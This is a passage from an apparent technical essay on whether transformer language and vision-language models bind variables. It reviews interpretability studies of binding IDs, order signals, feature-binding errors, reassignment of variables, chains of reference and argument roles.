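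### How attention adds the signals

Lee and colleagues found the directions that attention heads use to match order by comparing queries with the keys of right and wrong boxes. In symbols, they computed

$$\Delta C_{\text{order}} = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{same place}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{different place}\right]$$

where $q$ is the query at the end of the prompt, $k$ is the key at a box's label, $q\,k^\top$ is their outer product and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many texts. "Same place" means that the box and the item in question have the same place in the order. The researchers asked about the same item every time while shuffling the list, so what remained after the subtraction should be due to order and not to the item's name. They then counted how many directions were needed to account for 99 percent of the difference.

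The method was first tested on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where the correct number of directions was known. It found that number when the head had enough dimensions to keep the signals apart, but not when the signals had to share dimensions.

The number of directions the language models used to represent order, usually two or three, didn't seem to depend on how many items were in the list. That would help explain why neighbouring groups blur together, because fitting twenty groups into the same few directions as five puts neighbours closer to each other. The first and last groups would be easier to pick out because they have neighbours on only one side.

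Since an attention score is a product of query and key, it can be split into parts that add up:

$$q \cdot k = q_{\text{order}} \cdot k + q_{\text{lexical}} \cdot k + q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k$$

In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, one head relied more on the lexical part than on the order part. The order part also raised the score of a wrong box, and neither part explained the whole score. A head can therefore attend to the right box even when one signal partly favours another box, as long as the right box has the highest total score.

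### A blurred signal and a wrong answer

The swaps in these experiments deliberately make the signals point to different groups. In ordinary text they all point to the same group, so a blurred order index need not cause a mistake. With the invented weights from before, a question about Joe gives jam a score of 3.99 + 3 + 1 = 7.99, while ale and pie get 2.42 each. The probability of "jam" is above 99 percent, even with the same wide bell curve that the lexical signal outweighed in the swap.

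Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same in Gemma 2 2B. When they made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated. When the lexical and reflexive signals matched nothing in the text, the model relied on the imprecise positional signal, and its answers scattered around the index. Accuracy in their attention-blocking experiments was 98 percent before any blocking, but they don't say how long those lists were.

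Other models make many more mistakes. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), a preprint from the company Efficient Computation, tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each text paired eight nouns with eight action words, then added 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. Qwen2.5 14B was wrong 2.1 percent of the time and OLMo 2 7B Instruct 5.7 percent. The other 14 models were wrong on 32 to 89 percent of 200 test questions. Many of them are older models, such as Pythia and OPT. The main test always used eight pairs, so it doesn't show how errors grow as the list gets longer.

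None of these studies measures that growth in the most capable current models. Bogdan and Lindsey included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their texts had only two people and two objects. Results from small models are a poor guide to how many pairs a leading model can track without mixing them up.

AI agents that use software tools also confuse entities in practice. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), agents from every model family tested always chose the right tool but sometimes used it on the wrong entity, such as by emailing the wrong person called Alex. However, these cases involved shared names and ambiguous instructions, so even a model with perfect binding could choose the wrong Alex if it misjudged which person the user meant.

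### Images with several objects

The evidence on error rates is better for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models a version of Treisman and Gelade's search task. The models always found the target when it was the only green shape among red ones, even with 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was around 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially with more.

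The number of objects therefore did not fully explain the errors. Campbell and colleagues tested this further by asking models to describe scenes. They counted the sets of three objects in each scene in which one pair shared one feature and another pair shared a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a set, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Models made the most errors in scenes with the most such sets.

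Assouel and colleagues connected these errors to a mechanism in Qwen2-VL 7B. To complete a caption that described every object in an image except one, the model first computed the remaining object's location, then used it as an index to retrieve the object's colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the location indices of two objects in the relevant layers, the model output the other object's colour 93 to 99 percent of the time.

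The index was weaker when objects shared features. To test whether this caused mistakes, the researchers replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with an average from images that had more varied objects but the missing object in the same place. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

| Objects in the image | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
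| 9 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.79 in the "varied" column reflects repeated features as well as the number of objects. With nine objects, each had its own colour and shape, but with 16 objects and only nine colours and nine shapes, some had to repeat. The repair is also slightly ambiguous, because an average over many images is less noisy than any single vector. Replacing the vector with an average from other shared-feature images would show how much of the improvement comes from averaging.

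More recent work suggests that the confusion comes from overlapping codes. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, compared how Qwen2.5-VL 7B represents different coloured shapes. Objects that shared one feature had moderately similar vectors, as expected if the model builds each vector from separate codes for colour and shape. When the model searched for a target, it attended mostly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that the single vector some vision models use to summarise an image encodes less than half of the information about which features go together.

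### Competence and performance

Someone who thinks these models have variables can reply that people make similar mistakes. Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what she manages on a particular occasion. A person who knows how to do long multiplication will still make mistakes with twenty-digit numbers, and we don't conclude that she has only memorised some answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the models' trouble with the middle of a list to human memory, in which the first and last items are also easier to recall. Campbell and colleagues point out that people combine the wrong features when they have to judge a crowded scene quickly.

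The reply is correct that a model's failure at 20 groups doesn't show that it lacks variables at three, since every physical system has limits. Campbell and colleagues go further and argue that binding errors are evidence of structure. A model with a separate detector for each combination of colour and shape would have no separate features to mix up. A model can report a yellow X that isn't there only if it represents "yellow" and "X" separately and reuses them for different objects.

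That argument supports reusable parts, but variables also require a reliable way to assign those parts. The system Rosenblatt described had reusable parts but no way to assign them, and it made this kind of error. To support variables, the competence reply needs independent evidence that the model has a general procedure and that something else interferes with it.

Ravulapalli and colleagues trained a probe to read the correct answer from a model's vectors. On questions that the models got wrong, its median accuracy was 29 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for picking one of the eight action words in the text at random. The probe's answer also changed with the question when the list stayed the same, so it wasn't just detecting which words were present. Some errors therefore seem to happen after the model has found the right binding, but in most cases the probe couldn't recover the correct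 answer.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also pushed the model's vector towards the probe's answer, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. This shows that the probe's answers are useful for correcting the model, but it shows less about the model's competence, because pushing towards a word favours that word however the experimenters chose it.

People often overcome their limits by taking things one at a time, and some models can do the same. The vision-language model Molmo 7B learned to write down each object's coordinates before counting the objects. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moved from object to object as it wrote them, although its training had never directly rewarded this. When they replaced its attention to one object with attention to another, the model wrote the other object's coordinates. They report that teaching other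 models to write down coordinates eliminated their binding errors and helped them with kinds of scenes they hadn't been trained on.

The models could bind features correctly once they dealt with objects separately, which suggests a limit on performance. But they needed extra training to do this, so they may have learned a new procedure, unlike a person who already knows how to multiply and only needs paper and enough time to get the right answer.

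The mixture of mechanisms is harder to reconcile with the competence reply. The model's reliance on order, words and pointers shifts with the group's place in the list and the answer's place in the clause. If the model had one general procedure for looking up a bound item, we would expect it to use that procedure throughout the list and make more mistakes in the difficult places. The shift doesn't rule out variables, since a computer can also keep several indexes to the same data. But it does mean that success on a short list, where order alone may be enough, is weak evidence of how the model handles a long one.

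### Noisy symbols or graded ones

The model's mistakes fall mostly on nearby groups, which may also indicate what kind of index it has. They would follow this pattern if "tenth" and "eleventh" were similar vectors. If the model instead stored "tenth" as a discrete symbol, no more like "eleventh" than like "second", and sometimes retrieved the wrong one, its mistakes would be scattered over the whole list. With Feng and Steinhardt's invented tags, too, the model could tell two groups apart only when their tags were far enough from each other.

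The order index is graded, but the process that uses it could still be symbolic. Such a process would sometimes select the wrong entity, usually an adjacent one, but it would always retrieve the information for a single entity intact. A fully graded process would retrieve a blend of information from several entities. Attention can produce such a blend because it returns a weighted average of values.

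The bell curve in the formula doesn't show which of these possibilities is right, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted it to averages over 150 swaps. The curve would be wide whether the model spreads its probability over several groups every time or confidently picks a single group that varies from run to run. Looking at the individual runs would show which is happening. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a head's order signal gave part of its score to a wrong box within a single text. This suggests some spreading, but it is only one head and one text.

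The lexical and reflexive signals are closer to what a classicist would want. Each raises the score of one group without changing its neighbours' scores, and has no effect when the item it refers to is missing.

The errors in images raise a different problem for the symbolic reading. Assouel and colleagues found weaker location indices when objects shared features, but an index that is independent of what it refers to should work equally well for similar and dissimilar objects. The index may still be independent of colour and shape. Before the model can work out which object is missing, it has to use colour and shape to match each object in the caption to a place in the image. This matching becomes less certain when several objects are partly alike, which would affect even a perfectly symbolic index.

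## Reassignment and chains of reference

In nearly all the texts discussed so far, each binding stays as the text first gives it, so Bob lives in Thailand from the opening sentence to the question. A variable in a program has to do more than hold one value. It can receive a new value, which is one of the six conditions, and it can get its value from another variable. This short Python program does both:

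```
x = 3
y = x
x = 5
```

The program leaves x at 5 and y at 3. Its second line gives y the value x has at that moment, which is 3, and its third line changes x to 5 without affecting y. To run the program correctly, a system has to follow the reference from y to x and replace x's value without changing y's.

### Updating and late computation

Suppose a text adds that Bob has moved to Norway. A system could *update* its record immediately, keeping only Norway as Bob's location. Or it could keep both bindings and work out the current one only when someone asks, a method we can call *late computation*. Similarly, a bank could store each customer's balance, or store only a list of transactions and add them up on request.

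A transformer can't overwrite a stored value as a computer does. Attention only carries information forward, so the later mention of Norway can't change the vector at "Thailand", and every subsequent token can still attend to that vector. At best, the model can write the new state into the vectors at later tokens, such as the full stop after "Norway", and attend to those instead. Experiments therefore have to test whether the tokens between the change and the question contain the current state, and whether the model uses it.

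Long series of changes are hard for a transformer. If it computes each change from the result of the one before, it needs at least one layer per change, because a layer can only use what earlier layers have produced. When the changes are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects, a network can combine them in pairs, since two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement. Eight rearrangements then become four, then two, then one, in three rounds instead of eight. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) reports that models trained or fine-tuned to predict where objects end up learn algorithms of this kind.

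### A small model trained on programs

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on nothing but short programs. It has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, so it is about 200 times smaller than Llama 3 8B. Each program has 16 assignments, with letters as variables and single digits as values, and a 17th line that asks for the value of one variable. Here is a shortened example:

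```
d = 2
f = d
b = 8
q = b
m = f
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for z, which gets its value from q, which gets its value from b, which is 8. The answer is three steps, or *hops*, away. The lines that lead from m to 2 are distractors. In other programs, the distractors branch off the queried chain, as "p = b" would here. The queries were split equally among one, two, three and four hops, and the programs usually contained several long chains, so the model couldn't succeed by finding the longest one and giving the digit at its end.

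For the first 800 steps of training, the model learned only that answers are digits. It scored about 12 percent, barely better than guessing among the ten digits. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent as the model learned to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second, rather than follow references. This often worked because long chains tended to start early in the program. When the answer was on line 1, the model got it right more than 90 percent of the time. In the last phase, accuracy rose to 99 percent and eventually above 99.9, wherever the answer was and however many hops the query needed. Six training runs with different random seeds all went through these phases.

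Wu and colleagues also left 10 percent of the possible variable-digit pairs out of a model's training data, and the model did about as well on a test that included them. So a model that has never seen "b = 8" can still use it. This is a weaker test than Marcus's, which uses values absent from training, because the model had seen every letter and digit in other pairs.

### Following one chain through the layers

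To trace the mechanism, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions, one token and one layer at a time. The second program had a different digit at the start of the chain, such as "b = 5" instead of "b = 8", so an answer of 5 showed that the vector at that token had been supplying the digit. For the chain from z to 8, the digit takes this route:

1. It starts at the "8" in "b = 8".
2. It moves to the "b" in "q = b".
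3. It moves to the "q" in "z = q".
4. It moves to the "z" in the query, and then to the colon, where the model gives its answer.

A few attention heads perform most of this computation. One head in layer 6, with some help from another in layer 7, handles the first hop. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handle the second and third, and three in layer 11 move the digit to the colon. The head in layer 8 contributes to both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model represents intermediate results in much the same way at each step.

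The "b" in "q = b" can't get the digit from the "b" in "b = 8", because the 8 comes after that token. But the vector at "8" can contain the name b. Wu and colleagues found 26 directions in the vectors at such tokens that predicted the name of the variable on the left, and 10 that predicted the digit. Swapping only these parts between programs worked 87 percent of the time for names and 92 percent for digits. The researchers had chosen the directions for how well they predicted the name or digit, not for whether swapping them worked, so there is less reason to suspect that the swaps worked through a route the model doesn't normally use.

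The model therefore seems to attach the variable's own name to its value. This is more like the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in Tulu 13b than like their shared tags. If a program assigned b twice, the name would not be enough to identify the later value, because both values would have b attached. Wu and colleagues don't say whether any of their programs reassign a variable, so their results are evidence about indirect reference but not about reassignment.

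The route also shows when the model resolves a reference. The "b" in "q = b" comes before the query, so the digit arrives there before the model can tell which variable will be queried. The model must therefore work out q's value on q's own line, and it presumably does the same for the distractors. This is closer to updating than to late computation. It would also give the right answer for y in the Python example, since a later change to x can't affect the value the model has already fetched on y's line.

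Wu and colleagues interpret their results differently and think the model tracks only the bindings it needs. They trained probes to read the value of every variable from the vector at the end of each line. The best probes got 31 percent of the assigned values right and recovered the complete state 9 percent of the time. But the probes' accuracy would also be low if the model kept each value at the right-hand side of its own line, which is where the values were found in the swap experiments.

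### The shortcut that stayed

The model kept the first-line shortcut after it learned the general mechanism. When the answer is on line 1 and the query needs two or more hops, the digit goes in layer 1 straight to the final colon, without passing along the chain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the shortcut and overrides it when the answer is on another line. The second-line shortcut, however, faded during training.

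The first-line shortcut causes errors in programs of unfamiliar length. In programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. This difference suggests that the model does not use the same procedure for the first line as for the others.

In programs with four hops, swaps work at the original digit and at the next token in the chain, but not at the tokens after that, even though the model nearly always answers correctly. The digit may travel by several routes at once, so replacing it on one wouldn't be enough. Or the model may shorten the chain from the other end, by replacing z's reference to q with a reference to whatever q refers to, so the digit wouldn't need to pass through every token.

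Some shortening would also help explain how the model, which never saw more than four hops in training, remained accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not on the first two lines. The model has only 12 layers, so it can't have followed 13 links at one per layer. If each layer replaced every reference with the one it leads to, the distance covered would double with each layer, and four layers would cover 16 links. However, these long chains may be easier than they sound, because if the programs still had 16 assignments, 13 of them belonged to the chain and at most three could supply a wrong digit.

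### Boxes whose contents change

Wu and colleagues' model shows that a transformer can learn to follow chains when it is trained on nothing else. Models trained on ordinary text and code may do something different. Researchers often test how well these models track changing states with a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. In the task, as described in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), the model reads a text that gives the contents of seven boxes, followed by 1 to 12 operations that change them, and has to list what each box contains. Only the boxes that an operation affects test whether the model tracks changes, since it can copy the contents of the rest from the opening description.

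Tests that use numbered boxes may underestimate how well models track entities. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even small models do much better when the changes happen in a story, and that people are far from perfect on the same stories.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the boxes task to look for updating, mainly in CodeLlama 13B, a model specialised for code. A typical text lists what is in each box, then gives instructions to add a watch to Box 1, take a jar out of Box 2 and move an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue it.

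If the model updated its record of each object's location as it processed the text, a probe might be able to recover every location at the end. Tang and colleagues trained a probe for each of 100 objects on the vector at the last token. For objects that the text mentioned, the probes identified the right box less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. A second set of probes predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question asked about. These were right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also looked for updated box contents at the tokens of each operation and didn't find them.

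Probes for the box's earlier contents and probes for its final contents worked best in about the same layers. If the model went through the operations one at a time in the layers above the last token, the probes for earlier contents should have worked best in lower layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel once it reaches the question. They suspect that it differs from the models trained on rearrangements because the box texts name every object they move, which lets the model pick out the right objects without simulating the changes.

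These results favour late computation, but a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful swap. The model could spread its record over several tokens or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. In Wu and colleagues' small model, probes also failed to find the full state, although swaps showed that the values were present on separate lines.

### Removing an object from every box

Language models seem to process a new object being put in a box much like ordinary binding. Tang and colleagues found four groups of attention heads that do this, with roles similar to those in the circuit Prakash and colleagues found in LLaMA 7B. The heads that first link the object to its box are mostly different from those that handle the opening list, but both sets pass on order information along the same directions.

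Removing an object works differently. CodeLlama marks the object itself as removed, whatever box the sentence mentions. To take the jar out of Box 2, a system should cancel only the link between the jar and that box, which with tensor products would mean subtracting jar ⊗ Box 2. When Tang and colleagues erased the removal mark from the vector at the object's name, the model listed the object again. Erasing it at the box's label did not bring the object back, even though a probe could read the mark more accurately there than at the object's name.

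The original task doesn't expose this flaw because each object appears in only one box, so removing it from everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which doing so would give the wrong answer, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the model left out an object that should still have been in the box, and how many of these failures they repaired by erasing the mark.

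| Text | CodeLlama 13B failures | Llama 3.1 70B failures | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

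The first kind of text is ambiguous because the hat was never in Box 0, so a reader might assume that the instruction contained a mistake and take the hat out of Box 3. The second kind has no such ambiguity, but CodeLlama still left out the other pill more than half the time. In the third kind, the larger model almost always let a later "put" override an earlier "remove", so the mark doesn't stop the model from binding a removed object again. The model's repair rate for this third kind is based on only about three failures.

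### Swapping two boxes

In their study of tags, Oh and Demberg used the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." It names no objects, so the model can't answer by collecting the objects mentioned alongside a box. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. They then ask the model what Box R contains after the swap.

A model that updated would bind R to the sock as soon as it read the instruction. On Oh and Demberg's account, the model leaves the original bindings alone and changes which tag it looks for. If R, S and T have tags 0, 1 and 2, the swap gives the rule

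$$\rho(0) = 1, \qquad \rho(1) = 0, \qquad \rho(2) = 2$$

A question about R starts with tag 0. The rule changes this to tag 1, which leads to the sock in the opening list.

They tested this by replacing vectors at different tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The object's identity went directly from "sock" in the opening list to the end of the prompt, while information about which boxes to swap went through the instruction and the question. If the model had rebuilt the list after the swap, we would expect the sock's identity to pass through a later vector that represented Box R's new contents. In another test, replacing the vector at the full stop after the instruction had some effect, but only on the answer about the box in the original question. Replacing the vector at the final colon had a larger effect, and did so for questions about all three boxes. The model therefore prepares something about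 the swap in advance, but apparently not a complete new list.

The circuit Oh and Demberg found has 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With the other heads replaced by their average outputs, the circuit scored 89 percent, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of the same size. One group of heads selects the tag. When they gave these heads the attention pattern from a text that required a different place in the list, the score of the object at that place in the original text rose by 6.79. When the other text differed only in its objects, copying the pattern raised the score of the new object by 0.26. These heads therefore specify the place in the list without carrying the object itself. The circuits in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 91 and 84 percent, compared with 100 and 99 percent for the full models.

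Oh and Demberg say that their findings agree with those of Tang and colleagues, and neither study found a rebuilt list. But Tang and colleagues describe a mechanism that gathers information in parallel, whereas Oh and Demberg's circuit works in stages because it has to find R's partner before it can find the object. The difference probably comes from the task. A question about a swapped box involves a short chain of reference, from R to S to the sock, which a pretrained model appears to follow here.

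Two swaps would be a harder test. Suppose the contents of boxes R and S are swapped, then those of S and T, and the model is asked what T contains. To answer from the original list, the model has to apply the swaps in reverse. T's contents were in S before the second swap and in R before the first, so T contains the rabbit. If the model applied the swaps in the order of the text, the first would not affect T and the second would lead it to S, so it would answer "sock". A method that ignores the order of the swaps can't get every box right. Oh and Demberg found that their results held with more boxes and an added distractor swap, but they left sequences of swaps for future work.

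### Old values that come back

A system that overwrites x's value can't later return the old one by mistake, because it is gone. Late computation leaves every old value available, so we should expect models that rely on it to make this mistake. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeatedly reassigning the same variable and then asking for its current value. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. The model was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without reassignments.

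Guo and colleagues explain these errors with a one-layer model in which the chance of copying a value is equal to the attention it receives. In the simplest case, the current value scores $s$ points higher than each of $k$ old values, and the chance of choosing it is

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^s}{e^s + k}$$

With $s = 2$, the current value's share of the attention is 88 percent with one old value, 48 percent with eight and 10 percent with 64. The current value is still the best match in each case, but the old values together get more of the attention as their number grows.

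Experiments on the full models support this explanation. Guo and colleagues renamed the variables in the earlier assignments of each failed text, so that the old values belonged to other variables and Qwen answered correctly. They then copied the keys at the old values from the successful run into the failed one, which closed about half the gap between the runs in the model's preference for the current value. Copying the key at the current value widened the gap. So the main problem is that the old values match the question too well. When Qwen answered with an old value, a probe at the last token still gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent, though this doesn't show that the model was using that information.

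Shifting attention from the old values to the current one raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 42 to 89 percent without making any correct answers wrong. The method needs a separate program to identify the current value first, so it shows a cause of the errors more than it offers a practical fix. In Qwen2.5-14B, a simpler version of the same adjustment corrected only 13 of the 491 errors in which the model answered with an old value.

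Studies disagree about which old values models return by mistake. Guo and colleagues mostly found recent ones. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) found that models tended to return the earliest values, and that in all 39 models tested, earlier information disrupted memory for later information more than the reverse. In *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), the wrong answers were mostly values from near the final update when there were few updates, and spread to earlier values as the number of updates grew. The number of updates may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

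More capable models can handle many more reassignments. With 256 old values and a brief chance to reason, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues then wrote logs of 2,048 operations that passed items among 16 slots, with each operation depending on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space on nine others. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. Because the models could write out their reasoning before answering, these results are weak evidence about bindings inside the network. They show that models that easily handle simple reassignment can still fail on long histories of dependent changes.

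### Whether late computation is enough

A system can reassign a variable without erasing its old value. Some databases only add entries to a log and compute the current value on request, and a program that uses one can still have variables. A strict critic could argue that a pretrained model never reassigns anything because the old binding stays in the text's vectors, but the same is true of the old entries in such a log. Such a system needs a lookup that reliably finds the latest entry and a way to cancel one entry without affecting others. Pretrained models meet the first requirement well when there are few old values. CodeLlama's way of removing objects fails the second requirement, and Llama 3.1 70B has the same fault less often.

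The evidence for indirect reference is stronger in Wu and colleagues' small model than in pretrained models. Wu and colleagues used swaps to trace a digit through a chain of up to three assignments. In pretrained models, the swapped boxes and Feng and Steinhardt's question about Elizabeth's favourite colour involve only a few steps, and one step in the question about Elizabeth uses a fact from training.

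None of these experiments combines reassignment with a chain, as the three-line Python program does. When asked for y, a model that resolved the reference at the line "y = x" will answer 3, while a model that stored only the link to x and followed it later will answer 5. To check how a pretrained model reaches the right answer, an experimenter could run a second program that starts with "x = 4" and copy only the vector at the "x" in "y = x" into the original run. If the answer for y then changes to 4, the model had already fetched the value at that token.

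## Is a binding ID a variable, an index or a label?

The experiments described so far are enough to judge four of the six conditions for variable binding. The other two concern items that can fill either role in a relation, and structures that contain other structures. There is much less evidence on those two.

### Four conditions with some evidence

**The role marker carries no information about the filler.** Binding IDs largely meet this condition. Feng and Steinhardt could average a tag over many countries and carry it over from a task about fruit to one about capitals, which would be hard to explain if the tag contained anything about Thailand. But models don't always use such tags. Tulu 13b stored a copy of the letter itself, and the small model trained on programs attached the variable's name to its value. A binding ID also marks a group rather than a role, so a marker for roles would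 have to pass this test separately.

**A variable should accept any value, including new ones.** Wu and colleagues' model could handle new pairings of familiar letters and digits. Marcus also required a variable to work with values that were absent from training, and none of the binding experiments tests this. An invented name isn't new enough, because the model splits it into familiar tokens. A stricter test would replace the part of the vector that represents "Bob" with a random pattern, both in the text and in the question, and leave the binding ID unchanged. If the model still answered "Thailand", it could bind a value that was absent from its training.

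**A binding can be changed.** Pretrained models only partly meet this condition. They handle a few reassignments well, but CodeLlama can't reliably cancel one binding without affecting others.

**Processes act on the role, whatever fills it.** The best evidence for this condition is the rule for swapped boxes, which changes the tag Gemma looks for and works the same way whether the box holds a sock or a toy. The condition seems to hold for simple lookups in short texts. The contents do make a difference in longer lists, where the model relies more on the words themselves, and in images, where the location index gets weaker when objects look alike.

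### Who did what to whom

In "Alice lives in France", the types of the two items determine their roles, because a country can't live in a person. In "Alice loves Bob", both items are people, so their types don't determine who loves whom. Alice and Bob are also in the same group, so both get tag 0, as they would in "Bob loves Alice". The order of mention doesn't determine the roles either, since "Alice is loved by Bob" mentions Alice first, as "Alice loves Bob" does, but reverses the roles.

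Easy questions may not reveal this weakness. If Bob belongs to only one pair, a model can answer "Who loves Bob?" by naming the other person with his tag. The text "Alice loves Bob. Carol is loved by Bob." is harder because it puts Bob in two pairs. A model that tracked only which people go together would have no basis for choosing Carol over Alice when asked whom Bob loves.

The two-part tags that Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found are somewhat like roles, since the relation part marks what a city is to Jose, whichever city it is. But Jose and the city can't switch places, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about relations like loving, where the same item can be on either side.

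Such relations are particularly hard for a transformer that reads from left to right. When the model processes "Alice" at the start of a sentence, it hasn't reached the verb, so the vector at "Alice" is the same in "Alice loves Bob" and "Alice is loved by Bob". Any record that Alice is the lover has to be at a later token, such as the verb or "Bob", so Feng and Steinhardt's scheme, in which each item has its own mark, can't fully explain how models represent roles.

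In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for roles in four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author." For each, they wrote a passive version with the same roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version with the roles reversed ("The author saved the lawyer"). They then compared the models' vectors at the end of each sentence or, for BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole text.

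In all four models, the original sentence was more similar to the one with reversed roles than to the passive with the same meaning. When 117 people rated the same kinds of pairs, they rated the passive as more similar to the original.

This shows that grammar has more influence than roles on these vectors, but a weak signal can still be a perfectly usable one. Suppose a sentence vector has a part of length 1 for roles and a part of length 2 for grammar, at right angles to each other, and that different roles or different grammar also give parts at right angles. The cosine similarity between the original and each of the other sentences is then

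$$\text{passive, same roles: } \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2^2} = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{active, roles reversed: } \frac{2^2}{1^2 + 2^2} = 0.8$$

These vectors would give the models' pattern even though a later layer could read the roles without error.

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for a hidden signal of this kind. They used 1,200 sentences in which one person gives something to another, written in 12 grammatical forms, such as "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman." They trained a classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient, and tested it on forms held out of training. Its accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. In the best layer, which was in GPT-2, accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which forms were held out.

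Attention heads gave a clearer result. A classifier using only the attention weights between the main words in each sentence reached 79 percent for the best head in BERT. It did about equally well however much the two sentences differed in grammar. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient in most of the 12 forms, whichever was the subject. Denning and colleagues conclude that models can extract roles, but that roles influence the models' representations less than they influence people's judgments.

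I would put little weight on the negative half of this for binding. If a model keeps its bindings on separate tokens, as the tag experiments suggest, we shouldn't expect to find them at the full stop. The positive half is also limited, because BERT can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, which current language models can't do, and nobody intervened on the head to test whether BERT uses what the head encodes.

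Behavioural evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, found that models can tell whether a verb is plausible given who is doing what to whom, though none matched the human pattern of results. Some of this sensitivity could come from having read many sentences about waitresses serving customers and few about the reverse, but no such imbalance helps with names like Alice and Bob.

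For the models in which researchers have found binding IDs, then, role reversal remains untested at the level of mechanism. The tag experiments suggest a way to test it:

1. Collect the vectors at the second name in many active sentences ("Alice loves Bob") and many passive ones ("Alice is loved by Bob"). The second person is the loved in the active sentences and the lover in the passive ones.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The names cancel out, and the difference should contain the marker for the role, if there is one.
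3. Add the difference to the second name in a new sentence and check whether the model reverses its answers about who loves whom.
4. Repeat this in sentences with other wording, such as "It was Bob that Alice loved", because the difference will also contain traces of "is" and "by".

A vector that passed the last step would mark the role of lover or loved, as Smolensky's role vectors do.

### Structures inside other structures

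None of the experiments on tags, order indices or pointers tests a nested structure such as "Ann believes that Bob loves Carol".

The stories used to study lookbacks come closest to requiring a representation of one thought inside another, since the model is asked what a character believes a cup contains. But on the lookback account, the model only needs to record who filled the cup and who could see it happen. The experiments provide no evidence that it forms a nested representation.

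Adding more tags would not be enough to represent nesting. The sentences "Ann believes that Dave hopes that Bob loves Carol" and "Dave hopes that Ann believes that Bob loves Carol" have the same innermost clause. If the model marked every word in that clause as something Ann believes and as something Dave hopes, the marks would have the same sum in both sentences, so they would not indicate whose attitude is about whose. The model could use separate directions for each level of nesting, but then it could only handle as many levels as it had directions for.

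A more flexible method would treat the clause as an item. The vector at its last token could represent "Bob loves Carol" as a unit and carry the tag for what Ann believes. To identify who Ann thinks loves Carol, the model would look up the clause and then look up the lover within it. Each level of nesting would need another lookup and so at least one more layer.

This method would need one vector to record that Bob is the lover and Carol the loved. Adding up tags is not enough for this, or whenever two bindings share a token.

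An interchange intervention could test for such a unit. The experimenter would take the vector at the end of the inner clause from a text where Ann believes that Carol loves Bob, and put it into the original run. The clause would be behaving as a constituent if this single replacement reversed the lover and the loved in the model's output about Ann's belief, but not if the experimenter had to replace the vectors at every word to get this effect.

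### Three readings of a tag

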